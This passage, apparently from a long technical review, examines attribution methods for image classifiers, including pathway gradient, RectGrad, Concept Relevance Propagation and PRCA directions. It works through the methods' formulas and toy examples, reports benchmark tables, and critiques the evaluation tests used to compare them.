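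Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) had already used activation and gradient to score units in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, but they looked for a critical path for each class rather than each image. They then reduced the network to that path and tested whether it could tell if an image belonged to the class. With 90 per cent fewer units in the higher layers, the reduced networks recognised 98.6 per cent of the images in their class but also accepted 11.0 per cent of other images. If there were ten equally common classes, about half of the accepted images would belong to other classes. A path that is sufficient to recognise a class may therefore be much less able to rule out the others.

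An inactive unit outputs zero, so both measures give it a contribution of zero and it cannot enter the path. Khakzar and colleagues consider zero a better baseline for units than black is for pixels. An inactive unit means its pattern is absent, whereas a black pixel may well be part of the object. Both measures also give no credit for a pattern's absence. If a lack of stripes helps the network rule out "tiger", the inactive stripe unit still scores zero.

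The selected paths are large. Khakzar and colleagues rank all the units in the network together, rather than selecting a fixed number from each layer. In most experiments they kept 10 per cent of the units in VGG-16, about 1.3 million out of about 13 million, and 30 per cent in ResNet-50. These percentages include inactive units in the total, so if half of ResNet-50's units are active for a photograph, the path contains 60 per cent of the active ones.

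### Holding the other units constant

Setting the unselected units to zero could switch other units on or off, which is the same problem pruning has. Khakzar and colleagues instead freeze each unselected unit at its value for the image. No gradient passes through a frozen unit, but the same units stay active and the output for that image doesn't change. The map is the gradient of the class score in this partly frozen network.

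In a network without shortcuts, this gradient equals the path weights of Lim and colleagues for the same complete path. Lim and colleagues multiply these weights by the image, while pathway gradient uses them unchanged. The two methods also select units differently. NeuronMCT ignores the sign of a contribution, so it can keep a unit that counts strongly against the class. In a residual network, the gradient can still pass through a shortcut between selected units in the frozen version, whereas the linear model of a complete path excludes such routes.

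Lim and colleagues' two-input network shows the effect of freezing a unit. Its units are P = −x₁ + x₂, Q = x₁ + x₂ − 4 and R = ReLU(P) − ReLU(Q) + 2, and its output is ReLU(R) − 1. At (1, 4), Q contributes least, so keeping only the top two units freezes Q at its value of 1. The network then computes −x₁ + x₂, which gives the correct output of 3 and a gradient of (−1, 1).

Khakzar and colleagues prove that the partly frozen network is locally linear, meaning that one linear formula holds for every image within some distance of the original. If h is a unit's value before the ReLU, the nearest point where the unit would switch is at a distance of

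|h| / ‖∇h‖

where ‖∇h‖ is the length of the gradient of h with respect to the pixels. The formula holds up to the nearest of these switching points. Frozen units cannot switch, and all the selected units have values above zero, so the distance is always greater than zero.

At (1, 4), the distances in the full network are 2.12 for P, 0.71 for Q and 2 for R, so the network's formula holds only up to a distance of 0.71. With Q frozen, the distances are 2.12 for P and 2.83 for R, so the formula holds up to 2.12, three times as far.

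The proof guarantees less than this example might suggest, because the full network is also linear around an image unless one of its units is exactly at zero. The practical benefit therefore depends on how much further from the image the formula holds, and Khakzar and colleagues do not report these distances for real networks. The formula also describes the partly frozen network, so in this example it leaves out Q's effect on the real output.

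### Results on three image datasets

Khakzar and colleagues tested the maps on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Birdsnap, a set of photographs of bird species. They used a small ResNet-8 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for the other two. For the least-relevant-first test, they recorded the change in the output of the original, unfrozen network. For remove-and-retrain, they trained three networks for each combination of map and share of removed pixels. This took more than a hundred training runs, so they left ImageNet out of this test. The table gives areas under the curves, and lower is better in every column.

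| Map | Retrain, CIFAR-10 | Retrain, Birdsnap | Least relevant first, CIFAR-10 | Least relevant first, Birdsnap | Least relevant first, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.046 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.702 | 0.243 | 0.028 | 0.085 | 0.044 |
| Input × gradient | 0.723 | 0.242 | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.043 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.041 |
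| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronMCT | 0.580 | 0.117 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad | 0.574 | 0.099 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| NeuronIntGrad, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.009 |

The path-restricted maps clearly beat the gradient, guided backpropagation, input × gradient and integrated gradients in all five columns. The plain gradient is the most useful comparison, because a pathway gradient is the same calculation with fewer units. On ImageNet, selecting units by NeuronMCT reduced the area from 0.046 to 0.010. In retraining, it reduced the area from 0.728 to 0.580 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.269 to 0.117 on Birdsnap. These differences are much more consistent than those of Lim and colleagues, who found that leaving units out helped insertion but not always deletion.

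Grad-CAM, however, does about as well without selecting individual units. In the retraining test, NeuronIntGrad was ahead of it by 0.010 on CIFAR-10 and behind it by 0.003 on Birdsnap. In the other test, they differed by at most 0.002. Khakzar and colleagues say the path maps and Grad-CAM perform equally, and the table has no error bars to support a finer distinction. Only the smoothed map is ahead of Grad-CAM in four of the five columns, and the two tie on ImageNet.

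The choice between the two contribution measures made little difference. NeuronIntGrad was noticeably better only in retraining on Birdsnap, where it scored 0.099 against 0.117 for the other measure, and it takes about 50 times as many passes through the network. Khakzar and colleagues also found that the two measures selected increasingly similar units in later layers.

Khakzar and colleagues ran the parameter randomisation test on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Both versions of pathway gradient passed, unlike guided backpropagation. The plain gradient passes the same test, so this result does not show that selecting units adds anything. Grad-CAM also appeared sensitive to the weights, but they consider the comparison unfair to Grad-CAM because its maps have so few cells.

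### Selection or smoothing

Khakzar and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's smooth heatmaps help it in remove-and-retrain. They smoothed the NeuronIntGrad map by morphological opening, which erases bright specks smaller than a chosen size and keeps larger bright areas. The smoothed map performed best of all in remove-and-retrain.

In retraining on CIFAR-10, replacing the plain gradient with NeuronIntGrad lowered the area by 0.154, and smoothing lowered it by another 0.050. On Birdsnap, the same steps lowered it by 0.170 and 0.009. Most of the improvement came before smoothing. But Khakzar and colleagues did not smooth the gradient or the pixel-level integrated gradients map, so the table does not show how much smoothing alone would have improved those maps.

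They might have gained a lot, since Song and colleagues improved most of their remove-and-retrain scores by blurring alone. Song and colleagues also found that blurrier maps tended to score better on CIFAR-10, one of the two datasets that Khakzar and colleagues used for retraining. Opening is a different operation from blurring, but it also uses only the finished map. The smoothed map's lead over Grad-CAM is therefore poor evidence that the smoothed map describes the network better.

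The same problem appeared in an earlier paper on this approach, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019). Both of its maps, PruneGrad and PruneGrad-Mid, were finer than Grad-CAM's, but only PruneGrad-Mid beat Grad-CAM in retraining on CIFAR-10. The paper explains that PruneGrad's maps are grainy and don't completely cover the important features. When the test removes the highlighted pixels, parts of each feature stay visible and the new network can learn from them, so a grainy map can score poorly even when it finds the right feature.

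The way the test replaces pixels may add to this. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) cites several studies that found possible pitfalls in filling removed pixels with a fixed value. For example, if the filled pixels trace the outline of a bird, the retrained network may recognise the bird from the outline. A solid rectangle over the bird would hide more, so the test would again favour coarse maps, regardless of how either map was computed.

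*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) also objects that a retrained network is only a surrogate. The least-relevant-first test avoids this objection because it uses the original network. The path maps did well in that test too, which strengthens the case for selecting units. But graininess probably matters in this test as well. If a map scatters low scores across the object, parts of the object are removed early, whereas with a smoother map the background is removed first.

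The results therefore support the claim that selecting units improves the plain gradient map, but they do not show why. The selected units might carry the information the network used, or selecting them might only make the map more compact. A fair test would average every map over the same coarse grid before scoring it. If the path map still scored better than the gradient map, compactness alone would not explain the difference. Repeating the test with randomly selected active units, a control also missing from the pathwise experiments, would then show how much the improvement depends on which units are selected. Khakzar and colleagues report neither test, and they show the effect of keeping more or fewer units only in pictures.

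### Units as groups of pixels

Khakzar and colleagues' own explanation for the improvement is that scoring pixels one at a time ignores the correlation between pixels of the same object. Removing one pixel from a fox's ear hardly affects a good classifier, but removing the whole ear might. Ideally, one would compute a single Shapley value for the ear, but nobody knows in advance which pixels belong together, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

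Some methods search for a group of pixels directly by optimising a mask. They need extra assumptions, such as that the mask should be small or smooth, because otherwise the search can find adversarial masks. Khakzar and colleagues argue that the network's units already provide suitable groups. Training has made each unit respond to a pattern of pixels that tend to occur together, so a unit's contribution is indirectly the contribution of a group.

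The paper claims that removing a single pixel from an object would not affect an ideal classifier in any coalition, meaning whichever other pixels are present. This cannot hold for every coalition, because one could then remove the object's pixels one by one without ever changing the score, and the classifier would still recognise the object after it had disappeared. The argument works better for tests that remove one pixel from an otherwise complete image, where the remaining pixels can make up for the loss.

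Pathway gradient uses the contributions only to decide which units to keep. It then uses the gradient to score each pixel individually, rather than giving each group of pixels a shared score. Two neighbouring pixels in the ear can still receive very different scores, which may be why smoothing helps.

The comparison between integrated gradients on units and on pixels is consistent with the explanation. On Birdsnap, for example, moving from pixels to units reduced the retraining area from 0.242 to 0.099. However, the two maps also differ in their baseline, and only the pixel version multiplies the gradient by the image. Since NeuronMCT does almost as well, the improvement does not seem to depend much on Shapley values. Applying integrated gradients to patches of neighbouring pixels would test the role of grouping more directly.

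### Later paths in vision transformers

The scores in the table date from 2021 and come from convolutional networks. No later study appears to have measured them again with equal smoothing for all maps or with randomly selected units. Later researchers have looked for influential paths of units, but mostly for other purposes. For example, in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) used layer-wise relevance propagation to select paths linked to errors in classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They reported a fault detection rate of 96.75 per cent, compared with 89.90 per cent for a method that examines units individually.

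In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that divide an image into patches and process them through layers of attention and feed-forward networks. They selected one neuron from the feed-forward part of each layer. Each layer has 3,072 or 4,096 of these neurons regardless of the number of patches, so what they call a neuron is closer to a channel than to a unit.

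They argue that scoring neurons separately can miss how information passes through the layers. In two transformers with almost the same structure but different pretraining, the neurons with the highest individual scores lay in nearly opposite layers. Their alternative is a joint attribution score for the whole path:

score = (w₁ + … + w_N) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂w₁ + … + ∂F/∂w_N) dα

Here w₁ to w_N are the actual values of the chosen neurons and F is the probability of the correct class. The integral averages the gradients as all the chosen neurons rise together from zero to these values. The algorithm starts at the lowest layer and at each step adds the neuron that gives the highest score.

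This score does not generally equal the joint effect of the neurons. For example, if F = 3w₁ + w₂ and the neurons' values are 2 and 1, raising both from zero to these values increases F by 7. The joint score is (2 + 1) × (3 + 1) = 12, because it multiplies each value by both gradients. The algorithm also maximises this score directly, so the high joint scores that Wang, Liu and colleagues report for their own paths are weak evidence.

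Their experiments on the networks themselves are more convincing. They set the chosen neurons to zero and measured the change in accuracy on ImageNet. One comparison method selected the neuron with the largest activation in each layer, and the other, influence pattern, followed integrated gradients from the input upwards. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Network | Largest activation | Influence pattern | Neuron path |
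|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |

ViT-B-16 and MAE-B-16 each have 36,864 of these neurons, and the path contains only 12. Removing those 12 had a modest effect on ViT-B-16 and a large effect on MAE-B-16. Doubling the values of the chosen neurons raised accuracy on all four networks, by between 2.04 and 7.28 points. A large activation was a poor indicator of a neuron's influence, which supports using gradients or contributions to select units.

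Wang, Liu and colleagues also tested whether a few neurons are enough to classify an image. For each class, they used 40 images to choose five neurons per layer, set all the other feed-forward neurons to zero and classified the remaining ten images. Accuracy was 54.1 per cent, less than one point above the 53.2 per cent they got when they chose the neurons by activation. The neurons used for each test image depended on its true class, so the choice itself may have carried information about the answer. The attention layers also stayed intact, so the five neurons per layer did not produce the result alone.

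They did not draw the paths as pixel maps or compare them with maps that use all units, so it remains open whether the improvement Khakzar and colleagues found over the plain gradient also holds for transformers.

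## Dropping weak units during backpropagation

Rectified Gradient (RectGrad) drops units during the backward pass, whereas pathway gradient ranks a network's units before computing the map. At every layer, RectGrad stops the signal at the units that contribute least to the class score. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method along with an explanation of why plain gradient maps look noisy.

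Earlier researchers had suggested that saliency maps are noisy because the scattered pixels really do matter to the network, because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, or because important pixels have small gradients once the score has levelled off. Kim and colleagues attributed the noise to irrelevant units that stay active. A ReLU blocks a unit only if its value is negative, whether or not the unit matters to the class. A unit that responds to a patch of sky can therefore be active in a photograph of a fox and pass gradient back to the sky pixels.

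### Evidence that irrelevant units stay active

In their first experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left 10 by 10 pixels of every CIFAR-10 training image with random values. They trained a small network with four convolutional layers on these images, and it reached 73.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.6 per cent for the same network trained on intact images. The patch contained no information about the class, but the saliency maps still gave it nonzero scores, so Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can be misleading.

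That conclusion is too strong, because a patch can be useless for the task and still affect the network's output. Convolutional filters respond to the patch as they would to any other part of the image. When Kim and colleagues later used this experiment to compare methods, every image had the same patch, so the network was not trained to ignore changes in it. A nonzero gradient is correct if changing the patch would change the class score, but Kim and colleagues do not report testing whether it would.

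The second experiment tests the explanation more directly. Kim and colleagues outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images, then switched off units in the intermediate layers in random order, either over the object or over the background. The correct class's lead over the next-highest class shrank more when they switched off units over the object. However, pictures of the layers showed no clear difference in how often the two kinds of unit were active, so the background units seemed to stay active even though they mattered less. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of switching units off and averaged it over 50 random orders, but they judged activity only by looking at the pictures. They left counting the active units to future work.

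### The rule applied to four units

If a is a unit's output and R is the signal arriving from above, the signal T that continues downwards is

T = R if a · R > τ, and T = 0 otherwise

The threshold τ is the q-th percentile of a · R over all units in the layer. With q = 98, only the top 2 per cent of units pass the signal on. Because each layer has its own threshold, the signal can't vanish completely before it reaches the input. There, RectGrad multiplies the signal by the pixel values and sets negative results to zero.

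Kim and colleagues illustrate the choice of rule with a layer of four units, whose outputs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the score

a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ + b

The contributions a · R are 3, 20, −100 and 0. At q = 50, the threshold is 1.5, halfway between the two middle values, 0 and 3, so units 1 and 2 pass the signal on. At q = 74, the threshold is about 6.7, so only unit 2 passes it on.

To turn this into a map, suppose the image has two pixels, both with value 1, and the units compute 3x₁, x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁ − 2x₂ before the ReLU. These invented weights give the outputs above. The table shows the pixel scores before RectGrad removes the negative ones.

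| Rule | Signals passed by the four units | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 10, −100, 0 | 113 | −190 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1, 10, 0, 0 | 13 | 10 |
| RectGrad, q = 50 | 1, 10, 0, 0 | 13 | 10 |
| RectGrad, q = 74 | 0, 10, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 |

Unit 3 has by far the largest effect, and without the bias b the class score is −77. Both RectGrad maps leave this unit out and give every pixel a positive score. Kim and colleagues intended this because a classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so they count a unit as important only if it raises that score. They rejected ranking units by output alone, which would select unit 1; by signal alone, which would select the inactive unit 4; and by the size of the contribution regardless of sign, which would select unit 3.

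The second and third rows match because guided backpropagation is a special case of RectGrad. When τ is zero, a · R exceeds τ only if the unit is active and the signal is positive, the same two conditions that guided backpropagation uses. RectGrad then gives the guided map multiplied by the image, with negative scores removed.

### Choosing units on the way down

As long as τ is not negative, every unit that passes the signal on is active. In a network without shortcuts, these units form a path, and applying Lim and colleagues' formula to that path gives the RectGrad map before negative scores are removed. Lim and colleagues choose units by comparing each unit's contributions across classes and keep a set number per layer, whereas RectGrad uses only the class being explained and keeps a set percentage.

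Pathway gradient ranks units by their contributions in the complete network, before it drops any. In RectGrad, dropping units in the upper layers changes the ranking in the layers below. Suppose unit U adds 5 to the score through one upper unit and subtracts 4 through another, while unit V adds 3 through the first. In the complete network, U contributes 1 and V contributes 3. If RectGrad has already dropped the second upper unit, U appears to contribute 5 and overtakes V. A unit with little overall effect can therefore survive because RectGrad has dropped the upper unit through which it lowered the score. The algorithm of Lim and colleagues also works downwards through the units it has kept, so it can keep such a unit for the same reason.

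### What survives a higher threshold

Kim and colleagues varied q for three photographs of cabbage butterflies, using an Inception V4 network trained on ImageNet:

- At q = 0, the maps were incomprehensible.
- They improved sharply up to q = 20 and then hardly changed up to q = 80.
- Between 80 and 90, they showed the butterfly along with nearby flowers or grass.
- Above 95, they mainly showed the spots on the butterfly's wings.

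The long plateau probably comes from inactive units. Most units output zero, so their contributions are zero, and a wide range of percentiles gives a threshold close to zero. In this range, RectGrad is almost the same as guided backpropagation multiplied by the image. The percentile must exceed about 80 before RectGrad drops units that guided backpropagation would keep.

The formula may also explain why the maps fail at q = 0. The threshold is then the lowest contribution in the layer, which is usually negative, so inactive units exceed it. In the four-unit layer, τ would be −100, and unit 4 would pass on its signal of 1,000 despite being inactive.

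The strongest regions stayed in the same place once q was above 20, so a higher threshold mostly removed the weaker areas around them. Kim and colleagues suggest that the wing spots may have influenced the decision most. They do not test whether the network could recognise the butterfly from its spots or would fail without them.

A shortage of units does not explain the sparseness. With q = 98, about 64,000 units would remain in the first layer of VGG-16, and together they could cover the image more than ten times over, unlike the units of a narrow complete path.

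### Comparisons with all-unit maps

For most comparisons, Kim and colleagues set q to 98. On ImageNet photographs, the RectGrad maps had almost no visible background noise. The other maps still had some even when the researchers kept only the highest-scoring 5 per cent of pixels, so trimming a finished map did not have the same effect. Pictures of the intermediate layers suggest that this is because weak background signals in the plain gradient grew on their way down to the pixels, while RectGrad removed them at each layer. The researchers also published maps for about 1,500 randomly chosen photographs, which reduces the concern that they picked favourable examples.

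The CIFAR-10 experiments used remove-and-retrain and keep-and-retrain. Keep-and-retrain deletes the lowest-ranked pixels and measures how much accuracy the retrained network loses. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Map | Remove-and-retrain | Keep-and-retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Saliency | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.554 | 0.444 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.550 | 0.427 |
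| DeepLIFT | 0.552 | 0.393 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.543 | 0.419 |
| Input × gradient | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |

RectGrad came first in both tests, but its lead over input × gradient in remove-and-retrain was only 0.002. With three networks per setting and no error bars, that difference means little. Its lead of 0.055 in keep-and-retrain is more convincing and suggests that RectGrad is better at identifying pixels that a classifier can do without.

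The competing maps may have been at a disadvantage, because Kim and colleagues trimmed them in these tests too. If they again kept the top 5 per cent, only about 51 of the 1,024 pixels had a score above zero. The smallest deletion covers about 102 pixels, so at least half of the deleted pixels would have been tied at zero. This could partly explain why several maps did no better than a random ranking. RectGrad's map is also sparse, so it probably had many ties too.

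RectGrad also put less weight on the background than the other maps, and its scores varied less between neighbouring pixels. In the random patch experiment, it gave the patch about as little weight as DeepLIFT. These results confirm that the maps are cleaner, but they only measure where the scores fall, so they don't show what the network used.

### Black boxes and dark glasses

In *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, Brocki and Chung (2020) tested RectGrad on a task where they knew in advance which pixels mattered. They placed a black square on 2,000 of 4,000 photographs and trained a network to detect it, which it did with 99.8 per cent accuracy. The network could only have relied on the square, yet RectGrad gave every pixel in the square a score of zero.

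RectGrad misses the black square because its final step multiplies the map by the image, and black pixels have a value of zero. In a similar test on photographs of faces, it highlighted the area around dark sunglasses instead of the glasses. Rescaling the pixel values only moves the problem to another colour. With values from −0.5 to 0.5, mid-grey becomes zero, and parts of a great grey owl disappear from the map. When Brocki and Chung removed the multiplication, the square and the glasses appeared in the map. The pathwise explanation would also miss the black square because of this multiplication.

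### Maps for other classes and random networks

RectGrad includes guided backpropagation as a special case, so it might also produce clean pictures regardless of what the network has learned. Kim and colleagues argued that it does not. They pointed out that the proof by Nie and colleagues assumes normally distributed values, and the product of activation and signal is not normally distributed. When they altered photographs very slightly to change the network's prediction, the RectGrad maps usually changed too. But the alteration also changes which units are active, which could by itself change the map.

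A cleaner test keeps the image fixed and changes only the class. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) did this with VGG-16 in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, a year before Khakzar and Baselizadeh published pathway gradient. They measured the correlation between the maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes. They also ran the pointing game on photographs containing several kinds of object, first with a separate map for each object's class and then with only the top class's map. If the maps depend on the class, the second version should produce fewer hits.

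| Map | Correlation between classes | Hits with each class's own map, % | Hits with the top class's map, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.44 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| RectGrad, sign ignored | 0.72 | 59.5 | 53.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1 | 48.9 |

RectGrad's maps for the two classes were almost identical, and using the correct class raised its pointing game score by only 1.2 percentage points. In the parameter randomisation test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it was as insensitive as guided backpropagation. *When Explanations Lie* found the same on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with q at the recommended 98. That paper also reports a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept guided backpropagation's maps identical even after early layers were randomised. These methods are therefore insensitive mainly to the later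 layers, but those layers decide between classes.

The fourth row of the table uses the rule that Kim and colleagues rejected, which keeps units with large contributions of either sign. Khakzar and colleagues found that this version responded to randomisation. Pathway gradient also ignores the sign when it ranks units, and it passed the same test. Insensitivity therefore seems to come from keeping only the units that support the class, rather than from leaving units out in itself. The pathwise explanation may have the same problem because it also favours supporting units, although its comparison between classes may help. It has not undergone the test.

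Kim and colleagues had rejected a similar rule, which ignored the sign in all but the last layer, partly because its maps often missed the object's distinguishing features or highlighted the background. But these less attractive maps may have been closer to what the network computed.

### Why the picture survives

The most recent test of RectGrad appears to be *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, from March 2025. It proves that, in a random network with one hidden layer, methods such as RectGrad approximately reproduce the image as long as the distribution of the weights favours no direction, even if it is not normal.

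As with guided backpropagation, the reason is that the average of the filters RectGrad keeps still points towards the image patch. A higher threshold leaves fewer filters to average, which should make the picture rougher without changing what it shows.

The general argument for deeper networks is weaker because it relies on RectGrad raising a layer's total contribution by removing negative terms, and a high threshold also removes small positive ones. If three units contribute 3, 20 and 5, keeping only the largest lowers the total from 28 to 20.

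The paper's experiments on VGG-16, with q at 90, still support its main claim. The RectGrad maps resembled the photograph when the weights were random, but with trained weights they kept the edges of a bird and lost the leaves and branches behind it. Training therefore helps remove the background, although the object's outline appears even without it.

Another experiment in the paper is directly relevant to the idea that weak units cause the noise. The researchers started the backward pass in a trained VGG-16 from either the strongest or the weakest 10 per cent of the active units in one layer. The two maps differed in how closely they matched the photograph when the units came from a low layer, but this difference shrank to zero in the higher layers. The researchers ranked units by output instead of contribution, and matching the photograph does not measure faithfulness. But if weak units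 in the upper layers were the main source of noise, the map made from them should have looked worse.

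## Relevance propagation through chosen channels or dominant routes

RectGrad restricts the gradient, while other methods restrict layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among a network's units, layer by layer, back to the pixels. One method lets relevance through only a few chosen channels. Another keeps every route through the network but gives the strongest ones a larger share. LRP divides a fixed amount, which makes it easier than with gradients to see how much of the score a restricted map covers.

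### Masking all but the chosen channels

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, introduced Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP). The method runs LRP from the class score down to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every unit outside the chosen channels to zero, and then continues to the pixels as usual. With the basic LRP rule, unit j passes this amount to unit i below it:

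(aᵢ · Wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · mⱼ · Rⱼ

The mask mⱼ is 1 if unit j belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. Everything else is the same as in ordinary LRP, so each map takes a single backward pass.

To try this on the small network with units A and B, we treat each unit as a channel. For the image (0.9, 0.4) and the z+ rule, keeping only A gives the two pixels relevances of 0.42 and 0.18, and keeping only B gives them 0.50 and 0. The two maps add up to the full z+ map, 0.92 and 0.18.

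The maps of all the channels in a layer always add up in this way if all the relevance passes through that layer, but the separate maps of the pathwise explanation are not guaranteed to. When CRP masks only one layer, it keeps all the active units below that layer. Its map therefore resembles the one missing from the fox experiment, which would start from one upper unit and use everything beneath it.

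A user can choose the channels by hand, but Achtibat and colleagues usually rank them by total relevance to the prediction and keep the highest-ranked ones. Masking the other channels in several layers at once leaves a path of channels through the network. Unlike a path of single units, this path can stay the same wherever a fox's ear appears in the image.

### One bird, several maps

The main example is a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast. The ordinary LRP map highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It does not show whether the colour or shape of these features mattered, or how much the feathers contributed. Achtibat and colleagues report that such maps highlight the head or upper body for almost every bird, whatever the species.

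Separate maps for the most relevant channels of one layer highlighted different parts of the bird. One showed the red stripe and another the eye. Two showed the dotted plumage on the torso, and a fifth showed the longer dots and stripes on the wings. Adding up the relevance in each map showed that the dotted texture contributed most to the prediction, even though the head stood out in the ordinary map. The head probably stood out because relevance spread over a large torso looks faint even when its total is high.

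People name these parts. For each channel, Achtibat and colleagues collected the images in which it had the highest relevance and described what those images had in common. They used relevance rather than activation because a channel can respond strongly to an image without affecting the prediction.

Four channels of a VGG-16 network all responded to buttons, and their activations on a given photograph were partly similar. For a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had mostly positive relevance, while a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. Selecting channels by activation could not have separated the evidence for the two classes.

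Achtibat and colleagues also traced relevance from one channel to the channels below it. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a channel that they named "animal on branch" depended on lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. Each step of this path has a readable description, unlike the steps in a path of individual units. But the diagram includes only the two strongest channels at each step, so it leaves out an unknown part of the calculation.

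### A watermark and a black border

Achtibat and colleagues ran the kind of test that Lim and colleagues' mantis example lacked. The LRP map of a photograph of a safe highlighted a watermark across the middle. They found the 20 channels with the most relevance in that area, set their outputs to zero one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four highest-ranked classes. The channels helped the network recognise the safe, but it did not depend on them. The map correctly highlighted a feature that the network used, but a reader could easily have overestimated the feature's importance.

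One of these channels also had high relevance for watermarked photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. In other photographs, it responded to a puma's whiskers or the threads of a spider's web, so removing it from the network would also remove legitimate evidence.

Achtibat and colleagues ran a user study to test whether the maps help people. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. For each method, 25 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at explanations and judged whether the border had affected the prediction.

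| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered, % | Correct when it did not, % |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference images | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in both columns. Ordinary LRP and SHAP came between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, and CRP's accuracy was higher than every other method's by a statistically significant margin. But how clear participants found a map was a poor guide to how much they could learn from it. They rated CRP the least clear of the five methods and the fine-grained maps of LRP and integrated gradients the clearest. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident in their answers, at about 77 per cent.

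The study does not isolate the effect of restricting the map to certain channels. Only the CRP group saw reference images, and these may account for much of the improvement. All participants knew which artefact to look for. Integrated gradients may also have been at a disadvantage, because with a black baseline it would give the black border a score of zero.

### From channels to learned directions

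CRP works best if each channel stands for one feature, but Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can be spread over several channels. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces channels with learned combinations of them.

At one position of a layer, the channel outputs form a list of numbers, a. A direction u is a list of weights with a total length of 1, and multiplying it by a gives the amount of that combination in the image. The relevance of the direction is

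R = (u · a) × (u · c)

where c lists each channel's relevance divided by its output. If c were the gradient, this would be input × gradient applied to the combination. A single channel is the special case in which u has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose a layer has two channels with outputs 2 and 1, and c is (1, 2). Each channel then has a relevance of 2, for a total of 4. The direction that weights both channels equally has a relevance of 4.5, and the perpendicular direction, which measures their difference, has a relevance of −0.5. The relevances of a full set of perpendicular directions always add up to the same total, so this split is as complete as the split into channels.

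Chormai and colleagues' first method, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), finds the direction with the highest average relevance over many images of a class. In the example, that is the direction with a relevance of 4.5. This exceeds the total because the other direction has negative relevance, although neither channel does. A map through one learned direction can therefore look more one-sided than the network's evidence, much like the map through unit P alone in the two-input network.

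### One direction against the whole layer

Chormai and colleagues compared these restricted maps with maps that use the entire layer. They used two VGG-16 networks with different trained weights and the newer convolutional network NFNet-F0 on 50 ImageNet classes, and a ResNet-18 on seven scene classes. They learned the directions from 500 training images per class and tested them on separate images.

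The test removes 16-by-16-pixel patches, most relevant first, and fills each gap from its surroundings. The score is the area under the curve of the class output, so lower is better, as with the deletion score. Some comparisons use estimated Shapley values instead of LRP.

| Network and method | Whole layer | Random direction | Most relevant channel | PRCA direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First VGG-16, LRP | 5.97 | 9.28 | 7.67 | 5.36 |
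| Second VGG-16, LRP | 4.98 | 8.22 | 6.81 | 4.91 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 3.75 | 5.46 | 4.55 | 3.84 |
| ResNet-18, LRP | 3.60 | 4.81 | 3.98 | 3.80 |
| First VGG-16, Shapley | 5.30 | 8.82 | 7.30 | 5.75 |
| Second VGG-16, Shapley | 4.98 | 8.06 | 6.93 | 5.56 |

The tests of the pathwise explanation and pathway gradient lacked a control like the random direction, which had the worst score in every row of the table. The choice of direction therefore matters, and restricting the map does not by itself explain the improvement over random.

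However, restricting propagation usually made the results worse. The most relevant channel alone did worse than the whole layer in every row. The PRCA direction did better than the whole layer in only two rows, and only the first difference, 0.61, exceeds the reported error of up to 0.30. With Shapley values, the single direction was clearly worse.

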